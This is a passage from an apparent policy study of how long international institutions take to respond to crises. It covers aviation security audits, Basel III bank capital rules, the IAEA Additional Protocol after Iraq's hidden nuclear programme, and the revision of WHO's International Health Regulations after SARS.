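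This route is available in few crises because it needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In September 2001, all five wanted to act. The resolution also relied on governments to report their own progress. Their reports, due by 27 December 2001, could show that a state had passed a law, but they were a much weaker check than a team of auditors spending a week in the country.

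### Is an audit duty a smaller step than a new rule?

There is a good argument that mandatory audits were easy for governments to accept. An audit requires nothing of an airport beyond what the existing standards require, and a government that has accepted those standards can hardly object to meeting them. ICAO also made the audits easier to accept by keeping the results secret and attaching no penalties.

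The audits took longer to arrange than new rules did. ICAO's Council adopted new rules on cockpits and screening in under three months but took nine months to approve the audits. The Security Council adopted a far-reaching rule on terrorist finance in 17 days. New rules can be quick to adopt because nobody will check compliance for a while, whereas an audit programme needs money and trained staff before it can begin. It could also expose governments that have been ignoring the rules.

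The ship and port code took fifteen months to adopt, which suggests the opposite. Its drafters had to write most of the requirements first, while ICAO could amend an existing annex and copy an existing audit programme. The amount of preparation therefore seems to explain these delays better than whether the measure was an audit or a rule.

Audits may matter more for what happens after standards are adopted. ICAO's auditors found that many states were struggling with standards that had been in force for years, and most of the states they revisited had improved. Without the audits, the December 2001 amendment would have made the response look complete in under ten months.

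## The 2008 financial crisis and the Basel III bank rules

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. In response, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, revised its non-binding standards. It published the new version, Basel III, 27 months after the bankruptcy. There was no worldwide treaty on bank safety to amend, and governments did not write one. No parliament had to ratify Basel III, but each country had to write it into its own law. More than eighteen years after Lehman's collapse, the United States has still not adopted the last part.

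### From Lehman's collapse to the final package

| Event | Date | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | 15 September 2008 | |
| G20 leaders hold their first summit | 14–15 November 2008 | 2 months |
| G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board | 2 April 2009 | 6½ months |
| The Basel Committee publishes Basel III | 16 December 2010 | 2 years 3 months |
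| The phase-in of Basel III begins | 1 January 2013 | about 4¼ years |
| The Basel Committee publishes the final package | 7 December 2017 | about 9¼ years |
| The phase-in of the 2010 capital rule ends | 1 January 2019 | about 10¼ years |
| The final package is due to start | 1 January 2023 | about 14¼ years |
| The European Union applies most of the final package | 1 January 2025 | about 16¼ years |
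| The United Kingdom is due to apply most of it | 1 January 2027 | about 18¼ years |

Lehman's collapse in September 2008 is the usual starting point for measuring the response time, but banks had already become reluctant to lend to each other in August 2007. Counting from then would add about 13 months to every figure.

Until 2008, the G20 was a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors from 19 large countries and the European Union. It has no legal powers or permanent staff, so its leaders could not regulate banks themselves, but they could tell existing bodies what to produce and by when. In Washington in November 2008, they set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for the most urgent steps. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, they asked for new rules on bank capital by the end of 2010, and the Basel Committee finished them two weeks early.

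Central bank governors had created the committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and it had already issued capital standards in 1988 and 2004. Its members were therefore mostly reworking text they knew well, as the experts who drafted the Chernobyl conventions had been.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was largely an existing body with more members and a new name. The G7 created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, the forum published recommendations for stronger bank capital and closer supervision. The FSB kept the forum's chairman, Mario Draghi, and its small secretariat in Basel. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) notes that the Bank for International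 Settlements hosts both the FSB and the Basel Committee there.

Membership doubled from 12 countries and territories to 24, plus the European Commission. The new members included China, India and Brazil. The FSB also had a wider mandate than the forum. It could look for weaknesses in the financial system, run early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund, and coordinate the bodies that write financial standards. Its members promised to apply those standards and to let other members review how well they did.

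But the FSB could not force anyone to keep these promises. Its charter created no legal rights or obligations. It could not write binding rules, inspect a bank or fine a government, and it made decisions by consensus. It became a legal entity only in 2013, as an association under Swiss law. ICAO's security auditors could not impose penalties either, but the standards they checked rested on a treaty.

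### How the delay moved from adoption to application

The Basel Committee's legal position is equally weak. Its decisions "have no legal force", and it relies on its members' commitments, according to *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). This made agreement easier. The negotiators were the regulators who would later write or enforce the national rules, and they needed neither a diplomatic conference nor a parliamentary vote to approve a text. They could also revise it without reopening a treaty, as they did in 2017.

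Basel III therefore has an adoption lag of two years and three months and no force lag. The slow stage came afterwards, when each country drafted its own version. A regulator copying a Basel standard into national rules can change the text, and can delay the start date without breaking any law, whereas a parliament ratifying a treaty mostly has to accept the text as written.

Basel III also differed from a treaty in having no minimum number of countries that had to adopt it before it took effect. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did not bind anyone until 22 states had ratified it, so no government had to go first alone. Under Basel III, a country that kept to the recommended starting date could find its banks holding more capital than foreign rivals whose governments had waited.

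This caused only a short delay in the first round. Eleven of the committee's 27 member jurisdictions had final rules ready for 1 January 2013, while the United States and the European Union (EU) each started a year late. With the EU countries included, most members were applying the first stage of the new capital rule by January 2014, an application lag of about five and a quarter years.

### What the capital rule required

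The best-known part of Basel III sets a minimum for a bank's common equity as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the money that shareholders have put into the bank plus the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses first. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. Under the standard method in use at the time, the weight was 0% for bonds of the most creditworthy governments, 35% for an ordinary home loan and 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating.

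Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of those government bonds, $100 billion of home loans and $65 billion of loans to unrated companies. It has $215 billion of assets but only $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, because the bonds count as zero and the home loans as $35 billion. The old minimum was 2% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank needed $2 billion of common equity. A loss of 1% on its total assets would have wiped that out.

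Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5%, or $4.5 billion for this bank, and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of $7 billion. The bank can use the buffer in bad times, but it must then limit dividends and bonuses. It may pay out at most 60% of its earnings if it is just below 7%, and nothing if it is just above 4.5%. The increase was larger than the change in percentages, because the committee also tightened the definition of common equity.

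Banks had eight years from publication to meet the full requirement. The minimum was 3.5% in January 2013, 4% a year later and 4.5% in January 2015. The buffer then grew by 0.625 percentage points each January from 2016 to 2019. The pace was deliberately slow because governments feared in 2010 that many banks short of capital would lend less rather than raise more, which would prolong the recession.

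The delay was shorter in practice than the official timetable suggests. By mid-2015, all the large international banks in the committee's surveys met the full 7%, less than seven years after Lehman's collapse and more than three years ahead of schedule. They probably moved early because investors judged them by the final figure.

### Where the final package stands in 2026

The 2010 rules still let large banks use their own models to set risk weights, and the results differed more than the loans themselves could explain. The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains its final rules, says the Basel Committee had noted a "worrying degree of variability" in these calculations.

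The final package of December 2017 limits the advantage a bank can gain from its models. Under its "output floor", the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the bank in the example used models to cut its risk-weighted assets from $100 billion to $60 billion, it would have to count $72.5 billion, and its 7% requirement would be about $5.1 billion instead of $4.2 billion. In January 2019 the committee added revised rules on market risk, the risk of losses on assets that banks trade.

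The package was due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year when COVID-19 struck, and some elements had a further five-year phase-in. According to the Basel Committee, at the end of September 2025 the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40%. The final standards had taken effect in more than 40% of members during the previous twelve months, so the package probably reached a majority when the EU's rules began on 1 January 2025. That would make the application lag for most of the package about 16¼ years.

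*Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, found that only about a third of jurisdictions had fully applied every revised standard by the same date. Neither Turkey nor India had any of them in full effect.

Britain was among the late starters. It postponed its rules three times, to July 2025, January 2026 and then January 2027, with a further year for banks that use their own models for market risk. The British regulator said it was unsure when other major jurisdictions would act and that it had considered competitiveness. But it shortened the transition, so full implementation was still due on 1 January 2030, according to MNI's *BOE* (2025).

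The EU has applied all of Basel III except the market-risk rules since January 2025. It postponed those rules twice because other jurisdictions were not making progress, according to a Council of the EU document. They are now due in January 2027, but the European Commission plans to offset their effect on affected banks' capital for three years (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). The rules already in force will not be fully phased in until 2033, more than 24 years after Lehman's collapse, according to Walker (2025) in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*.

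Both Britain and the EU were watching the United States, where regulators have rewritten their proposal twice. The 2023 version would have raised common equity requirements by an estimated 16% for the banks it affected, and a 2024 revision by 9% for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The proposals of March 2026 would instead cut the requirement for the biggest banks by 4.8%, Business Standard reported. The three figures cover different groups of banks, and the last includes changes that do not come from Basel III, but they show the proposals becoming less strict. On 1 December, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, expected a final vote before the end of the month.

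Wilkes (2026) reports in *Europe's next chore* that the American version also excludes the output floor, which leaves the EU to decide what to do about its own. Wilkes also reports that the Commission already plans permanent changes to its market-risk rules to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. The EU first delayed the rules to wait for others, and is now starting to change what they require.

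### Did the response work?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, treats the response to the financial crisis as a success from which governments could learn before a crisis caused by AI. It gives four reasons why the response worked: the harm hit all major economies at once, its causes were well understood, institutions with the necessary expertise already existed, and emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual obstacles.

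The most convincing argument is that the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Forum and the G20 all existed before the crisis and could expand their work without a treaty. Emergency powers explain the rescue of the banks better than they explain Basel III. The US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund 18 days after Lehman's collapse, while the capital rules took more than two years of ordinary committee work. No large bank failed in Canada or Australia, so the claim that every major economy suffered alike is overstated. A safer claim is that every major economy was exposed to the others' banks.

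Chatham House acknowledges that the success of the response "remains disputed". It also objects that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. The Basel Committee expanded from 13 to 27 members in 2009, in time for the work on Basel III, but the new members were mostly large emerging economies, and no low-income countries joined.

Long phase-ins and national changes more directly challenge the idea that non-binding standards are a fast way to respond. The evidence on phase-ins is mixed, because large banks met the 2010 capital rule early. National changes did more damage. In 2014 the committee's reviewers graded the EU's version of the capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. These reviews do have some effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, also from Risk.net, reported that regulators had addressed most of the 98 flaws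 identified in national versions of Basel III. The reviews seem to work best on drafting faults that a regulator is willing to fix, and they have not stopped governments from postponing or softening rules to protect competitiveness.

Still, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) predicts that under the new proposals US banks would hold modestly less capital than now but substantially more than before the crisis. The rules that countries adopted while the crisis was recent have largely survived. The final package reached national regulators a decade later, when memories of bank failures had faded and each government was more concerned about losing business to the others. The committee's reviews of how faithfully its members have applied the package run until 2030.

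## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and stronger inspections

In May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors began to uncover a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where the agency had been inspecting for years. The agency's member states had adopted the accident conventions five months after Chernobyl, but they took six years to agree on stronger inspections, which each country could then choose whether to accept. A few improvements came sooner, the first within nine months, because they relied on powers the agency already had.

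| Event | Date | Time since the first inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors begin work in Iraq | May 1991 | |
| The IAEA's Board reaffirms its right to special inspections and asks for earlier notice of new plants | February 1992 | 9 months |
| The Board agrees on voluntary reporting of nuclear trade | February 1993 | 1 year 9 months |
| The Board welcomes Programme 93+2 | December 1993 | 2 years 7 months |
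| The Board accepts the first part of the programme | June 1995 | 4 years 1 month |
| The Board sets up a committee to negotiate a protocol | June 1996 | 5 years 1 month |
| The committee agrees on a text | April 1997 | 5 years 11 months |
| The Board approves the Model Additional Protocol | 15 May 1997 | 6 years |
| 90 states have a protocol in force | March 2009 | almost 18 years |

### What the inspectors found

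Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and must sign a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check their nuclear material. Under Iraq's agreement, inspectors had visited Al Tuwaitha, a research centre where the country had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights of access in Iraq. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been doing secret work in many other buildings at Al Tuwaitha, some next to the ones they had been inspecting. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) report that Iraqi scientists at Al Tuwaitha had separated plutonium and enriched uranium,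 the two ways of making material for a bomb, and had worked on a component that helps set one off. Elsewhere, Iraq was building or already running larger plants, including two for enriching uranium and one for developing and making weapons.

The inspectors had help from foreign governments, which told the first team to look at a site called Al Tarmiya, led the second to places where Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment, and directed the sixth to a large store of documents about the weapons programme. The IAEA also used environmental sampling for the first time. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analysed single particles from the cloths. These particles can reveal nuclear work that a government has not declared.

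### Why earlier inspections had missed it

The agreement covered all the nuclear material in Iraq, but in practice inspectors checked that the material Iraq had declared was still where it should be. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities, so they had no right to enter neighbouring buildings.

Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the rules also let it legally withhold a good deal of information. It did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate it produced, because the concentrate was not yet pure enough for the main safeguards rules to apply. It had no firm duty to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and three large plants had not reached that point. Foreign companies sold Iraq specialized equipment, and their governments had no duty to report the sales.

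Other governments also knew more than the IAEA. In the year before the war, some were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its enrichment programme, and at least one already suspected Al Tarmiya. None gave the agency evidence about particular sites. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Al Tarmiya would have been enough. The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but its members regarded this as a hostile step that required a compelling case. By early 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, at the invitation of Romania's new government.

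### Using existing powers

In November 1991 Blix, still the IAEA's director general, asked the 35-member Board of Governors to confirm that the agency could use special inspections. The Board did so in February 1992, though it expected them to occur only "on rare occasions". It did not mention foreign intelligence as grounds for an inspection, which disappointed Germany and Belgium.

The Board also called on governments to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. India and Zaire had objected that such early information would be trivial and expensive to collect, and Germany had said it would be hard to know what was relevant. In response, IAEA staff let governments supply the details in stages. The change needed no new treaty because the 180-day rule was in the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement. The agency still had to revise those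 arrangements with each state.

North Korea soon tested the IAEA's old powers. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste, and Blix formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and it refused again when the Board demanded access. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which could not make North Korea comply either. The IAEA had detected the deception under the old rules, so better detection did not always require new law, but it could not force a government to let inspectors in.

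The Board's third early decision was weaker than the first two. In January 1992 Blix proposed that governments report their production of nuclear material and their trade in material and equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. Canada, Russia, the United States and others doubted that verification would be worth its cost. The scheme the Board approved thirteen months later was voluntary and included no routine verification. It covered trade in nuclear material and exports of equipment.

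### Programme 93+2

In 1993 an expert group advised the IAEA to go further, and the agency set up Programme 93+2 to work out the technical, legal and financial consequences. The name refers to the programme's start in 1993 and its two-year deadline for producing proposals. Staff studied the cost of existing inspections and tested environmental sampling in 12 countries.

In March 1995 the Board endorsed the principle that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations were both correct and complete, which meant looking for undeclared activities as well as counting declared material. This principle mattered more than any single technique. The old agreements had always covered all nuclear material, so the Board could present the principle as the correct interpretation of them.

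The IAEA then divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 needed no new legal authority and included environmental sampling in places inspectors could already enter, as well as wider use of satellite images and published information. The Board accepted the plan for Part 1 in June 1995, four years after the first inspections in Iraq. Part 2 contained the measures that the agency believed required each state's consent, such as visits to places that held no nuclear material.

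### Could the agency have reinterpreted its way to the rest?

Spain thought the Board might be able to avoid new agreements. Its delegate cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which states should read a treaty in the light of its purpose. Safeguards agreements exist to stop governments from diverting nuclear material to weapons. The delegate argued that the proposed measures served that purpose, so the Board could declare that the existing agreements allowed them.

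Egypt wanted a strict reading instead. The European Union and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, argued that anything beyond the existing agreements required further consent. IAEA staff were also cautious. They pointed out that each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not decide the agreement's meaning alone. A government could cooperate voluntarily, but it could also stop at any time.

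Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the Brookhaven *Review*, note that there was surprisingly little debate on this question. Most governments were willing to assume that the agency needed new authority, which avoided a long argument about which measures required it. This was probably sensible, because North Korea had just turned away inspectors who were using a power that the Board had expressly reaffirmed, and a power based on a disputed interpretation would have been even easier to defy.

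But Rosenthal and colleagues argue that now that a protocol exists, it is politically hard, and perhaps legally impossible, for the IAEA to claim the same rights in a country that has not accepted one. A successful reinterpretation would have applied at once to every state with a full safeguards agreement.

### What took the time

The committee that negotiated the protocol met from July 1996 to April 1997. As in the earlier cases, most of the delay came before the formal talks, but here governments spent those years arguing over and testing proposals. By June 1996 the United States had lost patience and wanted the Board to adopt the IAEA's draft unchanged. Most other members still had objections, and after twelve hours of debate the Board sent the draft to the committee.

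Many of the objections concerned access. Germany had worried in 1993 that the IAEA would look like an "international police force". Brazil's delegate described an installation that bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Governments also argued about how much notice they should get, with Syria and Saudi Arabia asking for at least 48 hours. In field trials, however, inspectors already on a site had reached the place they wanted to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, which suggests that governments wanted long notice more for political than practical reasons.

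Governments agreed early on that a state should be able to limit what inspectors saw, an arrangement called managed access, but they disagreed about which reasons should count. Germany wanted to protect enrichment technology, which could help other countries build weapons if it leaked, and at first also anything classified. The Netherlands objected that a government could then classify whatever it liked. The final text allows limits for safety and physical security, for commercial secrets, and for information that could spread nuclear weapons. These limits must not stop inspectors from establishing that a place contains no undeclared nuclear activity.

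Some governments also lacked the legal power to make private companies report their research or admit inspectors. Germany and Belgium suggested making the duty to report subject to national law. IAEA staff objected that a state could then cancel the duty by passing a law. The compromise required governments to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain information about private research and arrange access to some private premises.

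Members constantly complained about cost. Developing countries feared that inspections would use up money for the technical help they received from the IAEA, and Spain rejected any reform that needed a large budget increase. Blix asked members what price they were prepared to pay for confidence that the risk of nuclear proliferation was extremely small. They responded in part by dropping the routine reporting and checking of imports, and by leaving out a list of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses that the United States had wanted to include.

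The most common complaint was that the burden would fall on countries without nuclear weapons. In the Board's debate of June 1996, 28 of the 32 governments that spoke asked whether the new rules would apply to everyone. Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and did not want to accept inspections that their competitors in nuclear-armed states would escape. Germany was so reluctant at first that it took a phone call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change its position, according to Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite.

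The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT partly met this objection. When the Board approved the protocol on 15 May 1997, each announced which parts it would apply at home. The United States accepted everything except where national security was directly involved. Britain and France accepted measures connected with activities in countries without nuclear weapons. Russia and China accepted similar measures, but not the extra access for inspectors. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the Board could not have reached a consensus without these promises. India, Pakistan and Cuba, which were outside the NPT, insisted to the end that the protocol had nothing to do with them.

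### What the protocol adds

The Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state adds to its safeguards agreement, closes most of the gaps that Iraq had used. A state that adopts it must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, its plans for nuclear power, and its research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state must also report who makes certain sensitive equipment and where it exports that equipment.

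Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is happening there. To visit most places outside these sites, they must be trying to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give two hours if they are already inspecting the site, or less in exceptional circumstances. They can also take environmental samples outside declared facilities. At Al Tuwaitha, these rules would have let them into the buildings next to the declared facilities.

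The protocol still does not let inspectors search a country at will. They may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a phrase the committee never defined. A government can also still refuse them entry, as North Korea did, and answer to the Board.

### Which states have accepted it

States can decline the protocol, but a state with a full safeguards agreement cannot accept only part of it. Each state's protocol takes effect separately, so there is no single delay between adoption and entry into force. Brazil had suggested that none should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. That would have reassured governments that did not want to go first, but it would probably have delayed the first protocols for years.

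By March 2009, 90 states had a protocol in force. Five were the nuclear-weapon states, and the other 85 were slightly fewer than half of the 186 NPT members without nuclear weapons. If the obligation is meant to cover all 186, its application lag was therefore at least 17 years and 10 months. The number of states with a protocol in force has since risen to about 140. Counting every state makes the response look slower than it was, because many have little or nothing nuclear to inspect. In 2009, only six NPT members without nuclear weapons but with more than one nuclear facility had no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since accepted one.

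During the negotiations, Brazil objected that the protocol was discriminatory and its rules on access were too broad. Egypt wanted it to apply to all states, including those outside the NPT, such as its neighbour Israel. The protocol did not resolve either complaint, though both date from the 1990s and may not fully explain later decisions.

A country that accepts the protocol can later stop applying it. Iran agreed to apply it as part of the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* (2026).

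Saudi Arabia has a full safeguards agreement but has not signed the protocol. Its crown prince has said the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. In November 2026 Saudi Arabia was planning a nuclear agreement with the United States that would give the IAEA access at two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a site and at 24 hours' notice otherwise. The protocol sets the same notice periods, but The Jerusalem Post reports that under the agreement they would apply only at declared sites. To look anywhere else, the IAEA would have to request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea.

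## SARS, COVID-19 and the revision of international health rules

In March 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, issued a global alert about SARS, a deadly lung disease that had spread from southern China. Governments adopted new international health rules two years and two months later, and the rules took effect two years after that. But WHO's members had asked for the revision in 1995, and work on it had been slow, so it took about ten years from request to adoption.

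After COVID-19, governments amended the international health rules and negotiated a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, at the same time. The amendments took effect more than five and a half years after WHO declared an international emergency. The treaty has been adopted, but no state can sign it yet because governments have not agreed on one of its annexes.

### From the 1995 request to the SARS revision

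| Event | Date | Time since the 1995 request | Time since the SARS alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's members ask for a revision | 12 May 1995 | | |
| WHO issues a provisional draft | January 1998 | 2 years 8 months | |
| WHO issues a global alert about SARS | 12 March 2003 | 7 years 10 months | |
| WHO releases the first full draft | January 2004 | 8 years 8 months | 10 months |
| Formal negotiations begin | November 2004 | 9½ years | 1 year 8 months |
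| The World Health Assembly adopts the new rules | 23 May 2005 | 10 years | 2 years 2 months |
| The new rules enter into force | 15 June 2007 | 12 years 1 month | 4 years 3 months |
| States are due to have detection systems in place | 15 June 2012 | 17 years 1 month | 9 years 3 months |
| The last possible extension ends | June 2016 | 21 years 1 month | 13 years 3 months |

The first known SARS cases date from November 2002, and counting from then would add four months to the last column.

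### Rules for three diseases

In 1851 European governments met in Paris to discuss how to keep out cholera, plague and yellow fever without obstructing trade. A century later, WHO's members replaced a dozen older agreements with one set of rules covering six diseases. They renamed these rules the International Health Regulations in 1969. By 1981, after the eradication of smallpox, the rules covered only three diseases. Fidler (2005) points out in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* that these were the same three governments had discussed in 1851.

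The Regulations required a government to tell WHO about any outbreak of these diseases. In return, they limited the restrictions that other countries could place on its trade and travellers. Governments routinely broke both rules. A country that reported cholera could expect others to block its exports despite the Regulations, so it had good reason not to report it. The Regulations allowed WHO to act only on what the affected government told it. Once, in 1970, WHO published news of a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported, and its director general admitted that the Regulations gave it no authority to do so.

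AIDS was not on the list, so no country had a duty to report it. Experts considered adding it in the 1980s but decided against it, partly because governments were already ignoring their duties on the listed diseases.

WHO already had a quick legal procedure for updating health rules. Since 1948, its constitution has allowed the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its members, to adopt regulations against the spread of disease. These bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, much like tacit acceptance in shipping. But for decades governments made little use of this power except to shorten the list of diseases the regulations covered.

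### Eight years of drafting

The Assembly asked for a revision on 12 May 1995, and WHO hoped to finish by May 1998. It then moved the target to 1999, 2000, 2003 and finally May 2004.

Much of the delay came from trying to write rules for diseases that nobody had yet discovered. WHO first proposed that governments report syndromes, sets of symptoms such as acute respiratory illness, because a doctor can recognize these before anyone has identified the cause. A trial in several countries ran late and went badly. Officials found syndromes hard to report, and WHO could not set standard control measures for a syndrome that might have many causes. By February 2001 WHO had dropped the idea. It proposed instead that governments report any urgent health risk of international concern, and began to consider including chemical and nuclear risks as well as infections.

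The old Regulations had listed the strictest measures a country could take against each disease, but the new rules also covered unknown diseases, for which nobody could write such a list. WHO had suggested compulsory arbitration for disputes over excessive restrictions, but the proposal soon failed, and WHO settled on issuing recommendations during each emergency, which governments would be free to ignore. Its staff also spent years checking that the new rules were compatible with world trade law.

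In 1997, without waiting for new rules, WHO set up a network to look for outbreaks using news reports, the internet and private organizations as well as governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the network identified and investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. WHO officials sometimes argued that the old Regulations authorized this work, but Fidler, a lawyer, says they were wrong. He also suggests that the network's success may have made the revision seem less urgent.

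The network made outbreaks harder to conceal, which helps explain why governments were willing to let WHO use unofficial information. News of an outbreak would probably get out anyway, and a government facing a false rumour online could benefit if WHO checked the facts before other countries closed their borders.

### What SARS changed

China did not report the SARS outbreak to WHO until February 2003, about three months after the first known cases. The delay broke no rule, because the old Regulations did not cover a new lung disease. WHO issued a global alert in March and later advised travellers to avoid some affected places, although the Regulations gave it no specific power to do so. The outbreak was over by July, after nearly 800 deaths.

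WHO regarded its response to SARS as a trial of the changes it had been planning to the international health rules. The World Health Assembly endorsed the response in May 2003 and called for the revision of the rules to be finished. WHO released a full draft in January 2004, and in November more than 500 delegates from over 150 countries met for the first formal negotiations. After two more sessions, they agreed on a text on 14 May 2005, about six and a half months after the formal talks began, and the Assembly adopted it nine days later.

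Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" of the revision. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review written ten years after the outbreak, also credits SARS with adding urgency. The outbreak seems to have had much less effect on the contents of the revised rules, since by 2002 WHO had already proposed the wider scope, the use of unofficial sources, the emergency recommendations and a duty on governments to build up their own detection systems.

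Without SARS, the revision would probably have slipped again, because WHO had already missed several targets and had no full draft when the outbreak began. One reason to doubt that SARS sped things up is that governments finished a year after May 2004, the target WHO had been aiming for before the outbreak. Bird flu, which spread in Asia in 2004, added to the pressure.

Negotiators also had to settle disputes that had little to do with SARS. The United States wanted any country with evidence of a deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radioactive agent to give WHO information and samples. Brazil and Iran objected, and others feared that disputes about weapons would damage WHO's neutrality. The final text requires countries to give WHO information about any unexpected or unusual health event, whatever its origin. Nicaragua's proposal to apply the rules to Taiwan, which China claims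 as its territory, was also disputed until the final session.

The new Regulations took effect two years after WHO formally notified its members, so nearly half of the delay before they took effect was a waiting period set in advance. *International Health Regulations* (Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues, 2012) states that all 194 WHO members ratified the Regulations, but ratification was not required.

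The revised rules took force four years after SARS and twelve years after work on the revision began. Four years is the right figure for the response to SARS, but twelve is a better guide to how long governments might need if they had to start without a draft. They would probably have worked faster, though, if an emergency had come at the beginning.

### The duty to report within 24 hours

The 2005 Regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a test, which Baker and Fidler (2006) describe in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. When national officials learn of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government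 must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must also notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza.

British researchers tried a draft of the test on 30 events from 2003 important enough to appear in the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. The draft would have required notification of 12, including every event the researchers considered a possible international emergency. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the test works when officials know about an outbreak.

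These deadlines are much more precise than the duty to report a nuclear accident "forthwith" under the convention that followed Chernobyl. But the 48 hours begin only when national officials learn of the event. Before then, a village clinic may fail to report a cluster of deaths, or a laboratory may fail to identify the cause. Baker and Fidler expected such local weaknesses to cause more trouble than delays in national capitals. They also thought governments might still stay silent to protect trade and tourism.

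WHO can now use information from unofficial sources and ask a government to confirm it, and the government must respond within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which it had learned about from public sources. China provided information on 3 January. WHO had found out faster than it did with SARS, but China's response took longer than the Regulations allow, and WHO has no power to penalize a late reply.

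### Most countries missed the deadline for detection systems

The Regulations also required every state to develop "core capacities", such as laboratories, trained staff and a system for passing reports from local clinics to the capital. Governments had until June 2012 to do this, five years after the Regulations took effect. They could then ask for two more years and, in exceptional circumstances, another two. Baker and Fidler considered the long grace period a necessary compromise, because many poorer countries had a great deal to build. The Regulations required WHO and other countries to help, but provided no money for it.

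In June 2012 only 42 of 193 states said they had met the regulations' requirements, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015). Another 118 received extensions. By November 2014, 64 states said they had met the requirements, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do.

The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Implementation of International Health Regulations (2005) in the WHO African Region* (2012) reported that none of the region's 46 members had fully carried out its national plan by the deadline. In the Americas, 29 of 35 states received an extension to 2014, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office there.

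States gave WHO many reasons, including shortages of money and staff, wars, natural disasters and other outbreaks. WHO's reviewers added that many governments treated the Regulations as the health ministry's responsibility alone, although ports, airports and farms also needed to take part. They also complained that countries were focusing on extending the deadlines instead of expanding their capacities.

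By these figures, the application lag for building detection systems was more than eleven years and eight months, since only a third of states claimed to have finished by November 2014. The lag may well have been much longer, because the states assessed themselves, and *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a review of four commissions on the West African Ebola epidemic, warns that such reports are unreliable without independent checks. In an assessment quoted in *Failure of Core Capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, only 34% of countries had "demonstrated or sustainable capacity".

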